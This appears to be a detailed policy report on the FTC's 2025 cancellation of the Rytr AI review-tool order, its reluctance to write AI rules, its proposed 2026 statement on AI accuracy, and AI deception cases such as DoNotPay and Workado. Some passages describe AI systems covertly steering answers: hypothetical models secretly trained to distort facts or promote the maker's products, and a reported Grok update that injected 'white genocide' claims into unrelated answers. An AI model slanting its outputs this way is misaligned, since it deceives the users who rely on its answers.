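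The order more plausibly burdened other developers. It did not bind them, but their lawyers read it, and the trade group SIIA had warned of a chilling effect. A startup with an honest tool for helping customers write reviews might well have abandoned it in early 2025. If the FTC had found even two or three such companies, its case would have been much stronger.

Under the FTC's reasoning, the size of the burden does not matter, because any burden is undue if the order has no benefit. Its conclusion therefore rests entirely on the claim that the complaint was defective. The FTC did not argue that the ban would have been too burdensome if the complaint had been sound.

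The FTC quoted a standard from a 1987 case about the supermarket chain Albertson's, under which it decides whether to cancel an order by weighing the "affirmative need to modify the order" against the need for continuing it. The FTC (2000) had voted 5–0 to stop using the phrase "affirmative need" for companies' petitions, but it kept the balancing test. In Rytr, the FTC wrote that it could not "conceive of any need" to continue an order that wasn't based on a violation.

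### Could a sound order be an undue burden?

Suppose the FTC proves that a company lied about the accuracy of its AI transcription software, and orders it to stop lying and to have an outside laboratory test every new version for twenty years, at $50,000 a test. With one new version a year, the cost is tolerable. If the company later releases a version every week, the tests will cost $2.6 million a year, and it may leave known errors unfixed to avoid paying for more tests.

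Most people would call that an undue burden, and the White House's wording seems to cover it. The reasoning in Rytr does not, because it first requires the FTC to find a flaw in the complaint, and the complaint in this example was sound.

When the FTC cancelled an order against Chevron in 2025, it summarised several of its older decisions. Its *Order Granting Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* explains that the agency can ask whether an order's costs to the company "appear to outweigh any consumer benefits", a test from a 1983 case about Reader's Digest. Under that test, the agency could keep the ban on lying, which costs an honest company nothing, and reduce the testing to once a year.

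The FTC could have tried something similar with Rytr, because the White House had asked it to consider modifying orders as well as cancelling them. For example, it could have allowed review tools that add no invented details. That would have answered Holyoak's complaint that the ban covered honest uses, while keeping the part of the order that was hardest to object to. But once the FTC had decided there was no violation, it had no reason to compromise.

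This may reassure consumer groups. If "undue burden" means only that the FTC thinks the original complaint was legally defective, a company that really deceived its customers cannot escape its order by showing that compliance is expensive. But the FTC did not say this was the only kind of undue burden, and it could recognize others in a later case.

### Chevron, Exxon and Rytr

The FTC rarely cancels an order when no one bound by it has formally requested a change. In the previous 25 years, the agency had reopened a decision on its own initiative only "a handful of times" and had nearly always modified the order rather than cancelling it, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*. Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026) also calls the step uncommon without a petition from the company.

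One of the exceptions came only five months earlier, in July 2025, when the FTC cancelled an order against Exxon over its $64.5 billion purchase of Pioneer, another oil company. The order had barred Exxon from giving a board seat to Pioneer's founder, Scott Sheffield, whom the earlier majority had accused of trying to coordinate oil production with competitors. The Chevron order similarly kept John Hess, the chief executive of Hess Corporation, off Chevron's board after Chevron agreed to buy his company for $53 billion.

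Sheffield petitioned the FTC to cancel the Exxon order in March 2025. The FTC refused to consider his petition because the order bound only Exxon, even though it kept Sheffield out of a job. The FTC then promised to consider his arguments on its own initiative, obtained Exxon's consent and a waiver, and cancelled the order, announcing a vote of 3–0. Chevron and Hess were both bound by their order, so they could petition in the normal way.

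| | Chevron | Exxon | Rytr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final order | January 2025 | January 2025 | December 2024 |
| Who asked for the cancellation | Chevron and Hess | Scott Sheffield, whose petition the FTC denied | Nobody, formally |
| Public comments | 17 | Nearly 3,000, on Sheffield's petition | None invited |
| How the FTC acted | It granted the petition | On its own initiative, with Exxon's consent | On its own initiative, with Rytr's consent |
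| Cost of keeping the order, according to the FTC | Burdens on Chevron and damage to the FTC's credibility | A lawsuit by Sheffield that was using up FTC resources | A burden on AI innovation |

The FTC had a more concrete reason to act in the Exxon case than in Rytr, where nobody was suing. Sheffield had sued the agency in federal court, alleging violations of his constitutional rights, and the FTC complained that it had to spend money defending an order it no longer believed in.

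The FTC's legal reasoning was almost identical in all three cases. It found that the complaint had failed to plead a violation, that the order therefore gave consumers no benefit, and that keeping an order "untethered" from the law would undermine the agency's mission. Neither oil case involved AI, so the FTC could have cancelled the Rytr order on the same grounds even if the White House had never written the Plan. The finding of an undue burden on innovation therefore added little to the legal case. The Plan gave the FTC an occasion to review the order and a political reason to act.

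The outgoing majority made all three orders final in the last five weeks of the Biden administration, and Ferguson and Holyoak dissented each time. Chevron and Hess quoted those dissents at length in their petition, and in Rytr the FTC itself quoted Ferguson's. A vote by Ferguson against an order is probably the best clue that the order is vulnerable.

### Reactions

Mufarrige, the head of the consumer protection bureau, defended the cancellation on the day it was announced. He said that condemning a technology because someone could misuse it was "inconsistent with the law and ordered liberty". Ferguson had made the same argument in his 2024 dissent. It is not entirely fair to the FTC's complaint, which relied on the tool's design and on subscribers who had generated thousands of reviews, as well as on the possibility of misuse.

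Lawyers who advise companies mostly treated the decision as good news for their clients. Parker Poe thought the commissioners were trying to restrain the FTC by ruling out theories that rely mainly on speculation about what users might do. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, concluded that the agency now wants a concrete connection between a company's conduct and a violation before it restricts an AI product. Hogan Lovells cautioned that this Commission and later ones may be more willing to revisit their predecessors' decisions.

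The FTC published no dissent, because Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya, the three commissioners who had approved the order, had all left. When the White House announced the review, Maneesha Mithal, a law firm partner who used to help run the FTC's privacy division, called it another "signal of AI deregulation at the federal level" in Bloomberg Law's *FTC's AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025).

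The consumer group Public Citizen made the fullest objection to reopening settlements, though it was writing about oil companies rather than Rytr. In its comment on Sheffield's petition, Public Citizen (2025) called the practice "highly unusual" and argued that the FTC will be less effective if companies and the public cannot rely on settlements to last. It also saw the petition as part of a wider campaign of "corporate clemency", in which the Trump administration was dropping cases against large companies.

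The point about clemency fits Rytr poorly, because Rytr is a small company that had paid no penalty, and there is no evidence that it lobbied for the cancellation. The point about reliability is much stronger, since Rytr's order lasted only 371 days of a planned twenty years. A company that faces the FTC near the end of an administration now has a reason to sign any order the staff propose, or to stall, and then wait for the next majority. A competitor that removed a review tool to stay within the law has lost business for nothing. The FTC made the same case for stability in its 2000 notice.

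However, an agency that can never correct a bad settlement will leave some companies under unjust orders for decades. Small companies often settle because they cannot afford to fight, so a settlement is weak evidence that they did anything wrong. The best answer to both concerns is probably for the FTC to keep its power to cancel orders but take public comments first, as it does when a company petitions.

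### What happened to Rytr and to the other AI orders

After 22 December 2025 Rytr was free to sell a review generator again, as long as it did not violate Section 5 or any other law. It is unclear whether it resumed selling one. Hogan Lovells wrote soon after the cancellation that Rytr "currently markets itself" as a writing assistant with over 40 use cases, including customer testimonials. The tool may have been back, or it may never have entirely gone away. The lawyers may also have just taken their description from the complaint, which lists the same kinds of documents. The FTC did not mention in the set-aside order whether Rytr had any plans for the tool.

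The wider review has produced few public results so far. When the White House released the Plan, Bloomberg Law counted more than a dozen final orders, consent decrees and injunctions that the FTC would have to examine. Rytr's was the first that it cancelled. In August 2026, more than a year later, DiResta surveyed the FTC's work on AI and described no other AI order that the agency had cancelled or relaxed under the Plan. His survey is not a complete list, but law firms had followed Rytr closely and would have had good reason to publicise a second case.

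There are two likely explanations. One is that most of the FTC's AI orders concern companies that misled their own customers, and the current commissioners approve of those cases. In the set-aside order, they cited the settlement with DoNotPay, the "robot lawyer" company, as an example of proper enforcement. The other is that Rytr was the only case in Operation AI Comply that had divided the commissioners, so it was the obvious one to reopen first and perhaps the only one they will reopen.

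The other explanation is that the FTC can cancel by itself only the orders it issues through its internal process, such as Rytr's. If a federal court issued an injunction or approved a consent decree, the FTC has to ask the judge to change it, and judges apply a different test. In *United States v. Swift & Co.*, which Justia summarises, meatpacking companies wanted to be released from part of a consent decree that kept them out of the wholesale grocery business. The Supreme Court held in 1932 that the question was whether conditions had changed, not whether the decree had been "right or wrong originally". Courts have since relaxed the test in some kinds of cases, but they still begin by asking what has changed. The FTC's argument in Rytr, that the case was wrong from the beginning, would not fit that test well.

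The results of the review of investigations are harder to judge because the FTC investigates in private and can close a case without telling the public. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's AI Plan Urges Lighter Touch by FTC in Win for Microsoft* (2025) named Microsoft as a company that stood to gain. If the FTC has narrowed or dropped investigations because of the Plan, the companies involved may be the only outsiders who know. The commissioners must publish their reasons when they cancel an order, so Rytr remains the best evidence of what they consider an undue burden.

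## No new AI rules, and what the FTC uses instead

When the FTC canceled the Rytr order, it lifted a restriction on one company. Five weeks later, Mufarrige said the agency had no plans for AI rules, which would apply to every company. But some of its existing rules cover AI conduct, and in July 2026 it proposed a general statement on AI that could influence companies almost as much as a rule.

### The "no appetite" remark

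At the Privacy State of the Union conference in Washington on 27 January 2026, Mufarrige said "there's no appetite for anything AI-related" in the FTC's rulemaking pipeline (Coyer, 2026, *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids' Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking*). "When it comes to other rules, stay tuned," he added. "I think we've got ideas." He also said the FTC would be much more "sparing" with rules than it had been under President Biden.

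He was talking about rules, not enforcement. A headline such as National Law Review's *FTC Signals Pause on AI Regulation* (2026) is accurate only if "regulation" means writing new rules. Six weeks later, in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026) argued that people will not widely adopt a new technology unless someone deals with deception, and he listed recent FTC cases against AI companies.

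The "ideas" concerned fees in rental housing and subscriptions that continue until the customer cancels. Three days after the conference, the FTC sent the White House budget office two draft notices, one for each subject, that could lead to rules.

A bureau director supervises investigations and recommends cases, but only the commissioners can vote to begin a rulemaking. The remark therefore did not bind the FTC, and a footnote in Mufarrige's March speech says that the views in it are his own. The FTC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities (2026)* (2026) is better evidence because it comes from the Commission itself. It named no AI rule, complained of "overactive rulemaking" under Biden, and said that Congress had meant the agency to be a "cop on the beat" and "not to make the rules". That account of the agency's history is selective, because Congress expressly gave the FTC power to make consumer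 protection rules in 1975, as the statement later acknowledged.

Commissioner Meador was just as firm at a privacy conference in spring 2026. Speaking for himself, he said the current FTC would not issue "ex ante regulations to set rules of the road for everybody" (Duball, 2026, *IAPP Global Summit 2026*). With only two commissioners in office, a proposal needs both votes, so Meador could block an AI rule alone. His opposition therefore matters more than Mufarrige's remark, at least until the Senate confirms a third member.

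The FTC came closest to a general AI rule in August 2022, when it asked for public comment on commercial surveillance, including errors and discrimination in automated decisions. The Biden-era Commission never proposed the text of a rule.

### How the FTC makes a consumer protection rule

Section 18 of the FTC Act lets the Commission issue rules that "define with specificity" which practices are unfair or deceptive. Unless Congress has given the FTC separate authority over a subject, as it did for children's online privacy, this is the only way for the agency to make such a rule. It involves these steps:

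1. **Advance notice.** The FTC describes the practices that concern it, its goals and the alternatives it is considering. It asks for public comments and sends the notice to two committees in Congress.
2. **Evidence that the practice is widespread.** Before proposing a rule, the FTC must have reason to believe that the practice is "prevalent". It can rely on orders it has already issued against the practice, or on other information that shows a widespread pattern.
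3. **Proposed rule.** The FTC publishes the exact text and its reasons, and takes comments again. If it expects the rule to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, it must also publish a preliminary analysis of the costs and benefits of the rule and its alternatives.
4. **Hearing.** Interested people can ask to speak before a presiding officer. If they dispute important facts, the officer may have to allow cross-examination.
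5. **Final rule.** The FTC explains how common the practice is, why it is unfair or deceptive, and what the rule will do to the economy, including small businesses.
6. **Court review.** Opponents have sixty days to challenge the rule in a federal court of appeals, which can strike it down if the evidence in the record does not support it.

Most federal agencies can skip the advance notice and seldom have to hold hearings with cross-examination. In 1978 the FTC proposed limits on television advertisements for sugary foods during children's programmes, and the Washington Post mocked the agency as a "national nanny", as Keith Fentonmiller recalls in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026). Two years later, Congress restricted the FTC's work on children's advertising and deliberately made its rulemaking harder by adding the advance notice and the economic analysis.

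The subscription rule shows what can go wrong. The FTC published its advance notice in October 2019 and adopted a "click to cancel" rule five years later. It had skipped the preliminary economic analysis because it thought the rule would cost less than $100 million a year, but the judge who presided over the hearing disagreed. In July 2025, a few days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, a federal appeals court struck it all down because the FTC hadn't done the analysis. In March 2026, more than six years after the first advance notice, the FTC started over with a new one.

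Another appeals court had already thrown out a rule on car dealers because the FTC had not issued an advance notice. A district court had blocked a ban on non-compete agreements, which the FTC had based on its antitrust powers rather than Section 18. In February 2026 the FTC formally withdrew both rules and restored the old version of the subscription rule. After losing three major rules in court, the FTC has practical reasons to prefer individual cases, whatever its commissioners think of rules in principle.

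Section 18 rulemaking does not always take that long. The FTC finished its rule on fake reviews in 21 months, probably in part because few businesses wanted to defend fake reviews. If the FTC had begun an AI rule on the day of Mufarrige's remark, it would finish in October 2027 at that pace, or in early 2031 at the pace of the subscription rule.

### What a rule adds to Section 5

Section 5 already bans deception, so a rule against a deceptive practice mainly changes what happens to a company the first time it is caught.

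Suppose a restaurant owner posts fifty reviews from invented diners. Under Section 5 alone, the FTC cannot fine the owner for a first violation. Under a rule against fake reviews, the FTC can ask a court for civil penalties straight away, but it must show that the owner knew the rule prohibited the reviews or that the circumstances fairly implied this knowledge. If the court counted each review separately, the maximum penalty would be about $2.65 million, though the court would probably award far less.

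A rule also makes it easier for the FTC to get refunds for consumers. In 2021 the Supreme Court held, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that the agency's power to seek injunctions does not let it recover money. If a company breaks a rule, the FTC can sue for refunds directly. Without a rule or a more specific statute, it usually has to win an internal case first, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

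Rules are also harder to undo than orders. To repeal a rule, the FTC must repeat the Section 18 procedure, which requires notice and comments and can lead to a lawsuit. It cancelled the Rytr order with a single vote and no public comments.

### The Consumer Review Rule

The FTC's main rule against fake reviews is the Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials. All five commissioners approved it in August 2024, including Ferguson and Holyoak, who dissented in Rytr six weeks later. It took effect on 21 October 2024 and is still in force.

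The rule prohibits a business from creating or selling a review or testimonial that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether the reviewer used the product, or what the reviewer's experience was. A business may not buy such reviews about itself if it knows or should know they are fake. It also may not pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, hide an employee's connection to the business in some kinds of reviews, use threats to suppress criticism, or buy fake followers to look influential.

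When the FTC announced the rule, it gave AI-generated fake reviews as an example of reviews by people who do not exist. But the rule applies whether or not AI wrote the review, so a restaurant owner who writes one by hand in the name of an invented diner also breaks it.

The rule's definition of a consumer review makes it hard to apply the rule to the maker of an AI writing tool. A consumer review must be an evaluation that someone has submitted and that appears on a website or platform for reviews, so a draft that stays on Rytr's website doesn't qualify. One could argue that Rytr's software "wrote" or "created" the dog shampoo review, since it made up nearly all the details, and that Rytr sold the result through a subscription. But the FTC would still need to find a published copy, and it had none in the Rytr case. The FTC announced its complaint against Rytr almost a month before the rule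 took effect, so it did not charge the company under the rule.

The rule applies much more easily to Rytr's customers. If the business whose name matched a subscriber's email address had posted its thousands of drafts after October 2024, the FTC could have sought penalties without deciding whether a toolmaker is responsible for what its users do. The FTC has begun sending companies warning letters under the rule.

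This partly answers the concern that cancelling the Rytr order left consumers unprotected, because the underlying fraud is still illegal and has become more expensive. But the FTC would have to find the businesses one by one, and some will be outside the United States or hard to identify. Stopping one supplier, by contrast, can prevent thousands of fake reviews at once.

### The Impersonation Rule and its unfinished extension

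The FTC's Impersonation Rule took effect in April 2024. It bans posing as a government agency or a business, and falsely claiming a connection to one. A scammer who calls someone and pretends to be a tax official breaks the rule with or without a cloned voice. Meador told the IAPP conference that scammers are using AI to "turbocharge" impersonation, and that the FTC is most likely to act on AI when it is used in scams, Duball reported.

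The rule does not cover someone who pretends to be a private individual, such as a grandchild who needs bail money. The FTC proposed to close that gap in February 2024, on the day it announced the rule. It also proposed to make suppliers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that customers would use their goods or services for illegal impersonation. Khan, then the chair, gave the example of software designed to make deepfakes of tax officials.

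The FTC has not adopted either extension. In its 2026 priorities, the FTC mentioned the Impersonation Rule only in a footnote listing rules and guides that members of the public had brought up when the White House budget office asked which federal regulations to cut or replace.

The supplier proposal uses the same "reason to know" standard that Ferguson and Meador accepted in the set-aside order. If the FTC adopted the proposal, a supplier of deepfake software could face penalties for its first violation. For now, the FTC would normally have to build a case under Section 5 and could only order the supplier to stop, so the supplier has much less to lose by selling the software until it is caught.

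### The proposed statement on AI accuracy

The FTC can also issue a policy statement, which explains how it reads existing law and intends to enforce it. On 1 July 2026 it proposed one about AI companies that secretly make their systems less accurate for ideological reasons. Ferguson and Meador approved the proposal 2–0, and the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July. The public had until 31 July to comment.

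The idea came from Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed eleven days before the FTC cancelled the Rytr order. In it, he told the agency to explain how Section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) also connects the proposal to an earlier order, which stopped federal agencies from buying AI models that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas".

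The FTC's argument has five steps:

1. AI companies have told consumers, directly or by implication, that their systems try to do what users ask for or expect, as well as technology and resources allow.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect a system to aim for accurate answers.
3. A company that steers answers towards some other goal, without saying so, is likely to mislead consumers about something important to them.
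4. It is no defence that the company did this to comply with state law.
5. If a state law requires a company to deceive consumers, it conflicts with Section 5, and federal law overrides it to that extent.

The FTC's example of deception is a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers "to correct what the developer believes are 'historical injustices' in the facts". Errors caused by a model's technical limits, such as a made-up court case, are not deception unless the company misrepresented how often they happen. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the FTC also accepts that users sometimes want fiction and that systems have to balance accuracy with goals such as brevity.

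A company can avoid liability by disclosing its other goals, but the disclosure has to change what users expect. A sentence in the terms of service may not be enough, and a single notice may not be either if the company's advertising later contradicts it.

### Is there a hidden promise of accuracy?

Most of the argument depends on the first two steps. If a company advertises a chatbot as impartial but secretly trains it to recommend the company's own loans, few people would object to a deception case. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), which campaign on digital rights and free expression, accept in their joint comment that ordinary deception law may apply when a company says a product does one thing and secretly designs it to do another. But they object to inferring a promise of accuracy from advertising for the whole industry.

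They point out that the FTC quoted chatbot advertising that makes quite different promises. xAI presents Grok as "truth-seeking" and "unfiltered", while Anthropic describes Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". A customer who chooses Claude for its safety may expect it to refuse some questions that Grok would answer. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy think tank, supports parts of the proposal and considers the concern behind it genuine. But it argues that under the FTC's own 1983 statement on deception, much of this advertising would count as puffery, or vague praise that reasonable people don't take literally.

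The three groups also wrote that the FTC had no survey or complaint data on what consumers expect. The FTC did cite data suggesting that people accept AI answers without checking them over 90 per cent of the time. That is good evidence that inaccurate answers can do harm, but it doesn't show what people think an AI system is designed to prioritise. A person might accept a chatbot's answer because it sounds plausible, checking takes time, or the question is unimportant.

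Ferguson criticised the FTC in 2024 for failing to identify a single published Rytr review. Fentonmiller similarly complains that the proposed statement does not identify a false advertisement or a deceived consumer. The comparison is a little unfair, because the FTC was accusing Rytr of breaking the law and the statement makes no accusation. It would be fair if the FTC brought a case on the same evidence.

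### Does reducing bias make a system less accurate?

The FTC worries that companies will distort their AI systems' answers in response to state discrimination law. Consumer and civil rights groups say the FTC misunderstands how bias relates to accuracy. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* argues that the FTC's position contradicts more than a decade of research on AI systems. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the statement.

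The objection is convincing in many cases. Suppose a tenant-screening system confuses people who have common surnames, and so attributes other people's evictions to Hispanic applicants more often than to other applicants. Fixing the error makes the system both fairer and more accurate. In other cases, fairness and accuracy conflict. For example, removing postcodes from a lender's model might lead it to reject fewer applicants from a minority group but predict defaults slightly less accurately.

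Even in the second case, it is hard to see who has been deceived. The customer is the lender, which may well want a model that lowers its risk of being sued. If the developer tells the lender that it removed postcodes to reduce the risk of discrimination, the lender knows what it is buying. The FTC's theory would be strongest against a developer that removed postcodes without telling the lender and kept advertising its predictions as the most accurate available.

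### Can Section 5 override Colorado's law?

The FTC's main example of a state law that might require deception is Colorado's AI Act. Colorado replaced the original act with a narrower one, SB 26-189, a few weeks before the original would have taken effect on 30 June 2026. The FTC suggested that even the new version may conflict with federal law, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains.

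From January 2027, the new law, SB 26-189, will apply to automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Developers must provide documentation to the businesses that use their tools, and those businesses must notify the people affected. If someone sues for discrimination under existing state law, SB 26-189 determines how to divide the blame between the developer and the business.

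The FTC objects that a developer could be liable for discrimination caused by its customers, and might alter its model's outputs to protect itself. This resembles Ferguson's objection in Rytr that a toolmaker should not be responsible for everything its users do. But Colorado limits the developer's liability to uses that it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or agreed to in a contract. The order the FTC set aside used a similar standard.

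Federal law can override a state law even without an explicit provision if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law is an obstacle to what Congress intended. The argument that a company cannot obey both is weak here, because the FTC says a company can avoid deception by disclosing what it has done. The three groups' account of SB 26-189 mentions nothing that would stop a developer from making that disclosure, and the law also requires some disclosures. A developer could therefore comply with both laws by reducing discrimination and disclosing that it has done so.

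The FTC could make a better argument that the state law is an obstacle. Arnold & Porter suggests the agency might say that Colorado pressures developers to change outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully. A large model may change in thousands of small ways after a developer trains it to avoid discrimination, and no notice could list them all. But this argument would at most justify blocking the law in particular cases, after someone showed what a developer changed and why it could not explain the change. Congress wrote Section 5 as a general ban on deception, not as a national plan for AI.

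The three groups stress that a policy statement cannot override a state law by itself. If a developer relied on the statement and ignored Colorado's law, Colorado could still sue, and the judge would not have to defer to the FTC's reading of Section 5. The developer could lose and owe damages despite following the FTC's advice.

### The free speech objection

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation consider the statement unconstitutional even if the FTC never mentions state law. They argue that developers make editorial choices when they select training data and choose which answers to prefer. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated similar choices by social media platforms as protected speech. To judge whether a company had suppressed accuracy, the FTC would have to decide which answers are accurate, including on disputed political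 subjects.

The groups ask readers to imagine the same policy applied to newspapers, which also promise accuracy and have political views. The FTC faced nearly this question in 2004, when it declined to challenge Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced" because it would have had to evaluate the network's news. Its chairman, Timothy Muris, called that a "task the First Amendment leaves to the American people, not a government agency", as Fentonmiller recounts.

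The FTC would probably reply that it is regulating advertising, and that the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. This is a good answer when a company has made a specific promise, such as that its chatbot takes no money for recommendations, because the FTC could check that promise without judging anyone's politics. But if the company has only promised to be helpful, the answer is poor, because the FTC would have to show that the chatbot's answers were wrong or slanted to prove deception.

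Free speech arguments can also be used against Colorado's SB 26-189. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the FTC that the law would violate developers' free speech by pushing them to train models in a particular way or add caveats to the models' answers. If Cato is right, a court might block the law under the First Amendment, and the FTC would not need its deception theory.

### Does the statement do the work of a rule?

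The statement was still a proposal at the end of August 2026, a month after comments closed, and it appears to have remained one into December. Even a final version would differ from a rule in several ways:

| | Rule | Consent order | Policy statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Every company it covers | The company that signed it | No one |
| Public comment | At least twice | Once, before the order becomes final | Optional |
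| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $53,088 | $53,088 | None |
| How the FTC can withdraw it | By repeating the rulemaking procedure | By reopening the case | By a vote |

The statement would have little legal force. In an enforcement case, the FTC would still have to prove that a company had deceived consumers under Section 5, and the company could argue that the statement misreads the law. In *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), the law firm BCLP describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of guidance and calls the FTC's request for comments on this one "curious". BCLP still advises clients to review their AI tools and their disclosures.

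That advice shows how a document with no legal force can change what companies do. An investigation is expensive even for a company that eventually wins. A developer unsure whether its disclosure is prominent enough can avoid the risk by adding warnings or by dropping the training that raised the question. The three groups suspect that the FTC left the standard vague to get cautious compliance without building the record that a rule requires. They cannot prove that motive, but the vague standard will probably make companies cautious whatever the FTC intended.

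In its 2026 priorities, the FTC said it was rescinding a 2023 policy statement on biometric technology, such as face recognition. It complained that the statement "prevents companies from innovating" because they fear the FTC will say their technology has a disparate impact. The 2023 statement was no more binding than the 2026 statement would be, so if it could stop companies from innovating, the 2026 statement could too.

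Not every policy statement has this effect. In February 2026 the FTC said it would not enforce parts of the children's privacy rule against websites that collect data only to check users' ages, if they meet certain conditions. The FTC can fairly safely promise leniency in a statement because it decides which cases to bring. With the accuracy statement, by contrast, the FTC would warn companies about conduct that no court has found deceptive and encourage them to doubt a state law that it has no power to suspend.

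The three groups cite a useful precedent from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms. In 2005 the FCC published four principles for an open internet and said it was "not adopting rules". Three years later, it tried to enforce them against the cable company Comcast, which had interfered with customers' file sharing. The D.C. Circuit overturned the FCC's decision in 2010 because the agency had not tied it to any power Congress had given it. The FTC would be in a better position in a deception case, since it could rely on Section 5, but its claim about state law is much closer to what the FCC tried to do.

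A more direct precedent on informal pressure is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The distributors stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship even though the notices were not legally binding. The FTC's proposal is less extreme because it doesn't name any chatbot that should be withdrawn, but companies would have a similar reason to comply.

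The FTC deserves some credit for asking for comments when it didn't have to. The Federal Register recorded 40 by late July, before the main groups had filed theirs. But comments on a policy statement have much less effect than comments on a rule. To write a rule under Section 18, the FTC would have to show that secret ideological steering is prevalent, let people question its evidence, and defend the rule in court. It would probably have trouble showing that the steering is prevalent, since it has not identified a company that does it.

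### Rules or cases?

Meador's best argument for case-by-case enforcement is that the FTC cannot predict what AI companies will do. He told the IAPP conference that the agency will see problems "we hadn't thought of even a year ago". Recent FTC rules have taken at least 21 months, and an AI product may change several times in that period. In a case, the FTC has to deal with an actual product and its customers, and if the FTC's theory is wrong, the result directly restricts only one company.

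This argument is strongest for rules that describe a technology in detail and much weaker for rules that ban a result whatever tool produces it, like the ones on reviews and impersonation. The Consumer Review Rule should still make sense when tools like Rytr are obsolete. Mufarrige said in March that he supports narrow rules if Congress has given the FTC authority, there is strong evidence of harm, and the rule addresses a clearly defined market failure. An AI rule could plausibly meet all of these conditions if, for example, it banned selling voice-cloning services to people the seller has reason to know are scammers.

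The best argument for rules is that companies can read them in advance and know that they apply to their competitors too. Meador said that enforcement actions also give notice to the market, but the reversal of the Rytr order showed how quickly a settlement can stop being a reliable guide.

Case-by-case enforcement also gives the FTC more freedom to choose its targets for political reasons. The three groups claim that it is already doing so. They cite reports that xAI's Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions after a 2025 update, and note that the FTC took no action. Under a rule, the FTC would still decide whom to sue, but a targeted company could at least compare its conduct to a published text, and the public could see which violations the FTC was ignoring.

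The FTC may not yet know enough about some AI products to choose either approach. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone. Ferguson said the findings could help lawmakers who have mostly relied on anecdotes, and would also inform the FTC's enforcement (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*).

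The Rytr case can be used to argue for or against writing rules. If the 2024 majority had put its theory about review tools into a rule, developers would have had a chance to comment, a court would probably have reviewed it, and Ferguson and Meador could not have cancelled it in one vote. But if the theory was wrong, as they believe, every honest seller of a review tool would have had to comply with it for years while the FTC went through the repeal procedure. Rules therefore suit conduct that almost everyone agrees is wrong, such as posting fake reviews, better than an unsettled question like how much a toolmaker should know about its customers.

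## AI conduct the FTC still treats as unlawful

In his 2024 dissent, Ferguson wrote that the law should punish people who lie or steal with AI "no differently than if they use quill and parchment" (quoted in the law firm Fox Rothschild's note on the Rytr cancellation). The FTC has mostly followed that principle since he became chairman. It pursues companies for their own lies and acts against toolmakers only when one of the three grounds in the set-aside order applies.

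One product can raise both problems. Suppose a company sells a chatbot that drafts legal letters. If a tenant uses it to invent a complaint against a landlord, the tenant has lied, not the company. But the company has deceived the tenant if it promised that its letters are as good as a lawyer's without knowing whether they are.

### Claims about what an AI product can do

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had neither tested whether the chatbot performed at the level of a human lawyer nor hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. This was an ordinary deception case. A company that makes a factual claim in an advertisement implies that it has evidence for the claim, so the FTC did not need to find a customer who had lost a dispute because of a bad letter from the chatbot.

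DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. All five commissioners, including Ferguson, approved the final order on 16 January 2025. The company had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It could keep selling the chatbot and could advertise it as equal to a lawyer if it had enough evidence, whereas Rytr's order had given Rytr no such option.

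The present leadership has also brought similar cases. Workado sold a detector meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. The company said that developing the detector with a broad range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, made it more accurate for the average user. According to DiResta, the FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained mainly to classify academic writing. The FTC's order, made final in August 2025, bars Workado from making false or unsupported claims.

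The FTC did not object to Workado selling a detector that made mistakes. Under this approach, a company can lawfully sell a mediocre detector if it is honest about the error rate, even though a teacher who relies on it may accuse an innocent student of cheating. A deception case does little to help that student, because the student is not the customer and never saw the advertisement.

In August 2025, the FTC sued Air AI, which sold business opportunities connected with conversational AI to entrepreneurs and small companies. The FTC alleged that Air AI, five related companies and their owners misled buyers about how much they would earn and whether they could get their money back, and made unsupported claims about how well the product worked. The proposed order would impose an $18 million judgment and ban the defendants from selling business opportunities.

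Under Ferguson, the FTC also settled a case it had brought under Khan against FBA Machine, one of the online-storefront sellers in Operation AI Comply. The FTC alleged that the company guaranteed buyers substantial income from stores run with AI-powered software and defrauded them of more than $15 million. The settlement included a $15.7 million judgment, which the FTC partly suspended because the defendants could not pay the full amount.

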